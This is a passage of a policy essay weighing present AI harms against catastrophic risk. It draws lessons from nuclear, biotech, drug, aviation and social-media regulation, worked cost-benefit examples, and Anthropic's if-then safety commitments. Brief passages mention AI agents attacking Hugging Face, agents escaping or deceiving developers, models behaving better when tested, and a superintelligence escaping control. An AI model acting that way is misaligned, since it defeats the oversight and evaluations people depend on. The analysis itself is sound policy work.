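If fear of extinction had taken over lawmaking, government documents should cover catastrophe far more than everyday harms. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate how well 684 federal documents, both proposed and enacted, covered 24 kinds of risk. Security, reliability and failures of governance received the most attention. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human work and the risks of many AI agents interacting received little.

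In the MIT AI Risk Repository's wider map of about 1,000 mostly American documents, privacy and transparency are among the five most covered risks. The five least covered include concentration of power, one of the harms that Gebru and her co-authors said the letter left out, and risks from multiple agents, such as the group that attacked Hugging Face. Both sides can therefore point to a neglected danger.

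These maps don't show what caused the pattern. They count documents regardless of how much each one changed, and they mostly leave out general laws, which provide much of the protection against fraud and discrimination. A better test would compare coverage of present harms before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction became a prominent topic.

Individual policy decisions also give mixed evidence. President Biden's order on AI came five months after hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, and it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But at Britain's international summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered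 effects on society. The organisers argued that other bodies were already handling the remaining subjects. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential agendas like this can make documented harms less visible.

Some lawmakers have resisted shifting attention away from present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

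Enthusiasm for AI may distract lawmakers from present harms more than concern about extinction does. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US states, finds that 83% of them discussed the benefits of AI for government services, while 58% discussed the risks.

Evidence about funding is sparse and fairly old. The Ford Foundation gave the DAIR Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so its yearly support rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms and related public-interest projects. Funding for this work continued after extinction became a popular topic, but foundations plan grants many months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given if it hadn't.

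### Whose interests does it serve?

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed the May 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics suspected a commercial motive, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors, and because politicians who are thinking about future models may leave current ones unregulated. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders add in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security) that expensive rules would protect the leading companies from start-ups.

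Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would choose this strategy. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply than talk of extinction does. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which a company trying to publicise danger would be unlikely to do.

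These are good reasons to doubt a deliberate plot, but a company can benefit from a rule without having planned to. The FTC chairman's complaint about moat-digging would apply whether or not there was a plot.

The distraction argument can serve companies too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download, so strict limits on powerful models would have hurt it. Companies have interests on both sides, so their motives are a reason to check their claims but are weak evidence of how large either danger is.

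### Does attention to present harms leave catastrophe neglected?

People who fear catastrophe sometimes make the opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention from extinction. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* advised policymakers to spend most of their limited time on urgent harms, and welcomed the move away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris. It argued that AGI was remote, and found no evidence that AI agents could soon do research even as well as an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. A government that had followed the advice would have had little time to hire people who could check such a finding.

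That mistake was a poor forecast, and caring about bias or fraud did not cause it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes a similar error among left-wing writers who dismiss language models as autocomplete, a view it traces largely to Bender. People who think AI is fake have little reason to prepare for more powerful versions, so others will write the policy. A person can take AI's abilities seriously and also care about workers, as Senator Sanders does.

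California's veto doesn't support the reverse charge, that attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk, either. The governor worried that the bill would burden the state's companies and thought it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He didn't claim that work on deepfakes had taken up the legislature's time, and a year later he signed both SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots.

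Public concern about present harms may even help people who want laws to prevent catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

### How smaller harms could add up

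The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the usual division between existential and social risks is a mistake. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single event ends humanity's prospects, for example when a superintelligence escapes control and takes the resources people need to live. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

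In her main example, set in 2040, AI has flooded public debate with fabricated evidence, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Weakened markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments struggling at home fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

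To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a blackout leads to permanent collapse only if engineers can't restore power, markets fail, and governments can't cooperate. If each failure independently has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 30%, the chance of all three rises to 2.7%, 27 times as high.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of the world recovered, so the example also shows resilience. Her scenario shows that accumulated harms could lead to catastrophe, but gives little idea of how likely this is. She accepts that not every social harm has existential consequences.

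Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways ordinary AI could worsen existential risks from other sources. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. The categories include many ordinary harms, so these experts evidently think catastrophe could come from something other than runaway AI.

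Present harms and catastrophic risks also have some of the same causes. A company in a hurry may release a chatbot before checking how it responds to a suicidal teenager, and may let a worrying test of its agents continue. Secrecy makes both problems harder for outsiders to discover. These shared causes are more useful to a lawmaker than the 2040 scenario, because a rule against hasty testing makes sense whether or not small harms can add up to a collapse.

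### Measures that serve both concerns

| Measure | Value against present harms | Value against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals products that repeatedly hurt users | Reveals agents that escape or deceive their developer |
| Outside audits | Check for bias and dangerous advice | Check for hacking ability and resistance to control |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report ignored complaints | Staff can report dangerous models before release |
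| Disclosure of training data | Helps artists and people looking for bias | Small |
| Labels on synthetic media | Make some deepfakes easier to spot | Small |
| Limits on computing power | Small | Slow the development of the most capable models |
| Protection against model theft | Small | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and hostile states |

The first three measures would help with both kinds of harm, but only if lawmakers draft them broadly. California's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers focus on catastrophic risk, so thousands of users could lose savings after bad financial advice without the developer having to report it. A wider definition of an incident would bring in far more reports, and the staff reading them might miss the few about escaped agents.

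Shared rules would still need experts in different kinds of harm. Someone who can show that hiring software discriminates against older applicants probably can't judge whether a model would help a terrorist grow a virus. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, as with nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators that watch particular sectors and share what they find. If a hospital regulator and a banking regulator each saw a few odd failures, they might have to compare them to learn that the same model was responsible.

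### When a regulator has to choose

Suppose a regulator has $10 million left in its budget. It could hire a team to handle consumer complaints, which would prevent about $60 million in losses from fraud and bad advice this year. Or it could spend the money on testing frontier models, to make a $1 trillion disaster less likely. Judged by money alone, testing is the better choice if it lowers this year's probability of disaster by more than

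$60 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.006 percentage points

One official puts the yearly probability at 1% and expects testing to remove a hundredth of it. That reduction of 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million, so she chooses testing. Her colleague agrees that testing would remove a hundredth of the risk but puts the probability at 0.1%. This makes testing worth $10 million to him, so he chooses the complaints team. They choose differently because they disagree about the size of the risk, not because either is distracted. Accusing each other of ignoring real victims or the end of the world won't settle that disagreement.

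The calculation leaves out some important considerations. It counts a $500 loss the same whether the victim is rich or can't pay the rent, which understates harm to the people Gebru and her co-authors worry about most. The complaints team could show results by the end of the year, while nobody would notice a disaster that testing had prevented, so a committee looking for savings would probably cut the testing first. If another agency already tests the same models, a second testing team would add less.

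Congress may face a similar choice over preemption, if legislators can establish federal powers over frontier models only by overriding state laws that protect people from present harms. Fiefia's proposal to divide the work between federal and state governments would avoid that choice.

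## What do comparisons with earlier technologies show?

Earlier technologies help show when institutions can control a danger, but they are poor evidence of when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Writers on both sides choose their examples knowing how each technology turned out. Someone who trusts institutions can cite aircraft, which became very safe, and someone who doesn't can cite social media.

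When comparing AGI with an earlier technology, it helps to know whether people could see the danger before it hurt anyone, and whether harm came in small steps, so that society could recover and learn from each one. It also helps to know how many people or organisations had to obey the rules, and whether anyone could check that they did.

| Technology | Danger visible before harm? | Small, recoverable steps? | Who had to comply? | Could anyone check? |
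|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | To some physicists | No | Governments | Largely, by tracking uranium and plutonium |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists feared harm that never came | Nobody knew in 1975 | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | Partly, through research grants |
| Medicines | Only with good testing | Yes for society, but not for the victims | Drug companies | Yes, from trial records and factory inspections |
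| Commercial aviation | Yes | Yes | Manufacturers and airlines | Yes, from inspections and wreckage |
| Social media | Partly | Mostly | A few large companies | Poorly, because the companies held the data |
| Frontier AI | Experts disagree | So far | A few developers, or anyone with a copy of a model | Partly, through chips and inspectors |

### Nuclear weapons

People who want a treaty on AI often cite nuclear weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI, counts the nuclear treaty system among its strongest precedents. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), technology executives and the UN Secretary-General have made the same comparison.

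The first attempt at international control of atomic energy failed within a year. In March 1946 a group of American experts, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as their main technical adviser, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. They saw no security in a system that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods", as quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. Under their proposal, only the authority would be allowed to run such plants, so finding one run by a country would be enough to prove cheating.

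The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed a ban first and checks afterwards. Neither side compromised, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

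A weaker system followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those with them promise to pursue disarmament. In the mid-1960s, US intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build a bomb. Only five more have built one since the treaty was signed, and one of them, South Africa, later gave up its weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes the treaty's share of the credit as debatable. US promises to defend allies probably also persuaded some countries that they didn't need a bomb.

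The nuclear nonproliferation system can detect a refusal to cooperate more easily than it can end one. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to reach agreement for the third time in a row. Iran had still not let inspectors into sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

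AI is most like nuclear weapons in its physical inputs, since a frontier model needs scarce chips much as a bomb needs uranium or plutonium. But uranium was less scarce than planners thought in 1946. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer practical. Better algorithms could similarly undermine limits on computing power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists further differences. Chips emit no radiation for an inspector to detect, private companies lead AI development, and anyone can copy a finished model, which has no nuclear equivalent. Governments also began negotiating after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and they have no such shared evidence about AI.

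The failed Baruch Plan may be more instructive than the treaty. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan's terms as a way to preserve American dominance. China's government could see Amodei's proposal to seek an agreement with authoritarian countries while tightening controls on their chips in much the same way.

### Recombinant DNA

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and a small committee asked scientists worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better.

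About 150 biologists met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most work with safeguards that depended on the risk. These included physical safeguards, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, among them James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money. Full guidelines followed in June 1976, and the NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978.

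The history comes mainly from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines. Supporters of liability law may like his account of the conference's last evening, when lawyers described how courts might treat a laboratory that caused an outbreak, and the alarmed scientists became more determined to agree on rules of their own.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this case. The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017, and its 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, slightly shorter than the biologists' pause. Opponents of AI restrictions can point out that the feared epidemics never happened. Historians also disagree about the biologists' conference. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos describes three rival accounts of it, as a model of responsible self-government,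 as a needless disruption of science, and as a self-serving way to avoid outside regulation.

Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of harm, because the participants couldn't have known that none would follow. That is fair to them, but the absence of harm is still evidence about how dangerous the work was. Laboratories did far more of it after the NIH relaxed its rules, and no epidemic followed, so the participants probably overestimated the risk.

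The comparison with AI is weakest on money. The NIH could enforce its rules through the grants that paid for much of the research, whereas AI developers fund their own. The biologists lost some months in a race for scientific credit, while an AI company might lose billions of dollars. Self-regulation also failed to end the dispute over the research. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

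### Medicines

Advocates of licensing for frontier models often point to medicines, which companies can't sell until a regulator approves them. This system's best-known success came when American regulators refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women elsewhere took for morning sickness.

A US company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judged the safety evidence inadequate and withheld approval for about a year despite constant pressure from the company. Researchers in Germany and Australia then linked the drug to severe birth defects, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives figures of more than 2,500 in Germany and 17 in the United States.

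When Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept thalidomide off the US market, she used a power the agency already had. Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, a rule Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. The thalidomide scandal then helped to pass a bill that was already before Congress. From 1962, it also required companies to provide substantial evidence that a new drug worked, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. The case therefore supports relying on existing regulators if they already have the power to block a product, but no agency has that power over frontier models.

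The American cases also show that requiring approval before sale may not control how a product is used before then. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in a loosely controlled trial while the FDA was still considering the drug, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. AI developers similarly use new models internally before any release that a licence might cover.

Two differences limit the comparison. A medicine has a stated purpose, so a trial can measure whether it works, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. An AI might also recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards, which a medicine can't do. Opponents of licensing argue that the 1962 law shows approval requirements can also do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and patients who died waiting for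 a good drug are harder to count than those injured by a bad one.

### Commercial aviation

People who expect engineers to make AI safe gradually often point to aviation, as LeCun does when he compares AI with jet aircraft. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell almost fortyfold, from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett.

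Much of the improvement in airline safety came from studying accidents. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in early 1954, Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and simulated repeated flights by raising and lowering the pressure until the metal cracked. Manufacturers everywhere could then design against the same fault. International standards adopted in 1951 make prevention, rather than blame, the purpose of an investigation. The United States has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

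Aviation's method of learning from accidents suits harms like bad chatbot advice and small escapes by AI agents. It works because a crash destroys only one or two aircraft, and the rest of the industry can learn from it. The deadliest accident in commercial aviation, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. But an industry can't learn this way from an accident that might kill millions.

AI also has no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators, who can demand evidence without the airline's consent. The outsiders who studied the attack on Hugging Face had only the access that OpenAI gave them. Even in a mature system, regulators can be slow to learn from accidents. The US regulator had left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the model only after the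 second crash.

### Social media

People who want AI rules soon often cite social media as a warning. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in May 2023 that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to do better with AI.

The record supports him on timing. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, began to apply to them in August 2023, almost 17 years later. In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, asked governments for new internet rules. Congress has still passed only narrow laws, such as a 2025 act on intimate images shared without consent, so a request from industry doesn't guarantee a general law.

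Social media resembles AI in that people adopted it quickly and a few companies held most of the evidence about its effects. Researchers still disagree about how much it has harmed teenagers' mental health, partly because they can't easily separate its effects from other influences on teenagers. Courts have similar difficulty isolating the effects of chatbots.

AI differs from social media in how fast harm could occur and how fast lawmakers have acted. Most harms from social media built up over years, so late rules could still do some good, although they came too late for the Rohingya in Myanmar. UN investigators found in 2018 that Facebook had helped to spread hatred against them before the army's massacres. With AI, the EU's duties for general-purpose models began less than three years after ChatGPT's release, so Europe has not repeated the full 17-year delay.

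### Atomic power and fusion

Two more examples concern whether a technology will arrive at all. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled thinking of a nuclear chain reaction soon after reading a report of the speech. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to the following day. The first chain reaction took place just over nine years later, on 2 December 1942.

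People who think AGI could come soon cite this story as a reason to doubt confident experts. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it may kill us.

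Rutherford's full sentence, quoted in Badash (1986), applied only to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a newspaper report from that week, left out the qualification. Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933. Szilard had no working design either. The patent he filed in 1934 relied on reactions in beryllium and carbon that could not have sustained useful power, and on particles nobody had observed. The missing reaction was fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, which chemists in Berlin discovered unexpectedly in December 1938.

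A careful reader in 1934 had little reason to prefer Szilard's view to Rutherford's. But the episode shows that a missing discovery can come suddenly, so the lack of a known way to give AI a world model, for example, is only weak evidence that AGI is decades away.

Sceptics can answer with fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei. No fusion plant yet supplies customers with electricity, although the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. British researchers announced in January 1958 that they had probably achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA, but withdrew the claim within months. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet after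 hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Fusion is an especially good reason to be cautious about extending trends. The main measure of fusion performance combines the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. By a common estimate, this measure doubled about every 1.8 years from the late 1960s to the late 1990s, yet no power station resulted. METR's time horizons could also keep doubling for years without producing an AI that can run a department.

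Fusion is a poor comparison for AI because the two differ in how useful partial success is and in how well they are funded. A fusion reactor that gives back 90% of the energy it uses is worthless as a power station, while customers already pay for AI that does 90% of a task. Fusion's timeline also depended on its budget. In 1976, US planners projected a demonstration plant as early as 1990 at the highest of several funding levels and never at the lowest, and Congress did not fund the faster plans. AI companies currently have no such shortage of money.

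### What hand-picked cases can support

Cases like these can't give a probability, because nobody knows how typical they are. Suppose historians collected 100 cases in which a leading expert dismissed a technology, and the technology arrived within ten years in only five of them. A writer could use Rutherford, one of the five, to make the experts look foolish, and could tell the same story if they had been wrong 50 times. A forecaster needs to know how often the experts were wrong, and people remember the famous mistakes much better than the correct dismissals. Herbert Simon's failed prediction about AI has the same limitation as evidence for sceptics.

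The historical record also couldn't include a case in which a technology wiped out humanity, because no one would be left to study it. A long list of dangers that people overcame is therefore weak evidence about whether they would overcome the next one.

Comparisons with earlier technologies are more useful for policy, because they show what made a measure work. Accident investigation works only if accidents leave survivors and evidence, and a treaty works only if inspectors have something to count. Anyone can check whether AI meets those conditions without knowing whether aviation or nuclear weapons were typical technologies. Hatz similarly finds that nuclear history can be useful when it shows that a policy would fail for AI.

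Even then, the effect of a past policy is often uncertain. For example, nobody can observe how nuclear weapons would have spread since 1970 without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Thalidomide gives the best evidence of the five cases, because companies wanted to sell the same drug in West Germany and the United States, both rich countries, and only the United States kept it off the market. The United States had a little over three times West Germany's population, so the German rate of birth defects from the drug would have meant about 8,000 American cases instead of 17. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957, about three years before the US application, and American doctors might have prescribed it less freely, but these factors could hardly explain the whole difference.

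In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) matches each comparison to a kind of AI. Nuclear-style controls may suit a dangerous system that needs large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, while the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model for a dangerous system that is easy to obtain. A model could move from the first group to the second overnight if somebody stole and published its weights, leaving a government that had prepared only for the first with the wrong rules.

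Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing their cases before looking at the outcomes. They might list every technology that a national academy of sciences formally warned about between 1950 and 2000, then record how much harm followed and what governments had done. This would give a better estimate of how often expert warnings come true, though almost none of the technologies listed would have been able to do research themselves, as AGI might.

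## What should governments do while the date is uncertain?

Governments can't wait for experts to agree on when AGI will arrive, because experts may still disagree when it does. Some measures are worthwhile whether AGI is near or distant, such as fixing widely used software faster and learning more about what frontier developers are doing. Costly restrictions are harder to judge because their value depends on how likely AGI is to come soon, how well the restrictions would work, and whether they would create dangers of their own.

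### The costs of acting too early or too late

Restricting AI too early would delay its benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, want the US government to prepare for a slowdown but warn against taking the decision to slow down lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. Early restrictions could also give lasting power to the officials who issue permits and the companies that hold them. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, with familiar harms such as inequality.

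Early rules can also leave out technology that later becomes important. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included strict duties for particular uses, such as screening job applicants, but none for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and negotiators had to add rules for the models behind it.

A government that acts too late may face harm it can't reverse. It can't undo an epidemic, for example, or recall a model once the weights are public. It can repeal a bad law, although the people who benefit from it will resist. This difference is a good reason to act early, but mainly with measures that are easy to undo.

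### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know what harm it will do and still be able to change it. At first they can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

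One of his examples is the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood how cars affected cities and air, millions of jobs and homes depended on them.

The dilemma could be worse with AI. Society had decades to learn about cars as it came to depend on them, but a developer could lose control of a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

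Collingridge preferred decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open and favoured systems of many small units over a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is developing in the opposite way, with a few companies building enormous data centres. A government that took his advice might require hospitals and public agencies to be able to switch AI suppliers or work without AI for a week. It might also give each new restriction on AI an expiry date.

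### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A measure costs $250 billion. If AGI is near, the measure lowers the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $1 trillion. If AGI is distant, it achieves nothing. The measure pays if

probability that AGI is near × $1 trillion > $250 billion

which means a probability above 25%. A government could therefore think that AGI is probably distant and still be right to act. But if the measure lowered the risk by only half a point, the probability would have to exceed 50%.

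The measure might also create some risk, whether or not AGI is near. For example, a licensing agency might help a future leader seize control of AI, or a slowdown might let a more reckless country take the lead.

| Added chance of a $100 trillion loss | Total expected cost of the measure | Probability of near AGI needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 billion | Above 25% |
| 0.1 percentage points | $350 billion | Above 35% |
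| 0.5 percentage points | $750 billion | Above 75% |
| 1 percentage point | $1.25 trillion | The measure never pays |

Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore disagree about a pause. Amodei expects very powerful AI soon but calls a pause undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In the example, he would count this risk as a large additional downside of the measure.

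A government can calculate what the measure costs for each life it saves, even though extinction has no agreed price. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves about 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, in expectation. That costs about $3,000 per life if AGI is certainly near, and about $300,000 if the probability is 1%. American transport regulators value preventing one death at more than $13 million, so by their standard the measure would be well worth its cost even at 1%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case.

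This reasoning can justify almost anything, because the stakes are so high that an official could defend any measure by guessing that it slightly lowers the risk of extinction, and an opponent could block it by guessing that it raises the risk. If the measure also raised the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points under either date, it would save lives on average only if the probability of near AGI exceeded 10%, and its $250 billion price would hardly matter. Governments would then gain far more from evidence about whether a measure works than from a better estimate of its cost.

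Preparing to act is much cheaper than acting. Suppose a government could spend $5 billion now on training inspectors and drafting rules, and then adopt the $250 billion measure only if clear evidence showed that AGI was near. The measure would then bring a $1 trillion benefit, or $750 billion after its cost. Preparing would be worth the money if the probability of near AGI exceeded $5 billion ÷ $750 billion, or about 0.7%. Even if clear evidence came in time in only one case out of ten, the threshold would be about 7%, well below the 25% needed to justify adopting the measure now.

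This is roughly what Fist and Khan mean by "low-regret" policies, which have few downsides if the risks prove overblown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) gives another reason to prepare. He expects governments to try to slow AI down soon anyway, after more incidents or faster progress frighten people, and thinks they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one.

### Resilience

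Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, partly because people are so bad at predicting AI's social effects. Many experts expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had mostly not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2025 guide, published by AI as Normal Technology. The guide also discusses a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo described what the world would look like in 2026. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded.

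A government can prepare for harm without knowing exactly what form it will take. It could pay more people to maintain software such as PHP, and help hospitals install fixes within days. It could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would hinder someone building a virus whether the instructions came from an AI or a textbook. These measures would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

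Kapoor and colleagues now call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think governments can rely on keeping them away from criminals.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes two ideas behind this approach: that people can control advanced AI without giving it the right goals, and that governments needn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. The second objection is strong because new defences can take years to build. Resilience is a sensible first use of public money whether AGI is near or distant, but it can't help after a disaster that leaves nobody to recover, so governments also need to prevent the worst outcomes.

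### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment postpones costly safeguards until a model can do something specific and dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises, or a regulator requires, that if a model has a certain capability, its development or release will not proceed until certain protections are in place.

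In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release a model with this capability only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. People who expect the capability soon would get protection soon, while those who expect it late or never would lose little beyond the cost of testing.

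The testing is difficult because the ideal experiment would have volunteers try to build real weapons. Developers therefore start with easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably not dangerous in this way, but one that does well may or may not be.

#### What happened to the thresholds

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic built its safety policy on if-then commitments in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, part of a set of safeguards it switched on in May 2025.

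But Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it had only a weak case to show them.

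In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It kept its existing safeguards but made protection against model theft by governments a recommendation for the whole industry. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for the evidence to convince everyone else. He also thinks that a company that paused alone would probably achieve little.

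Some readers were angry about the change, and one argued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky pointed out that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

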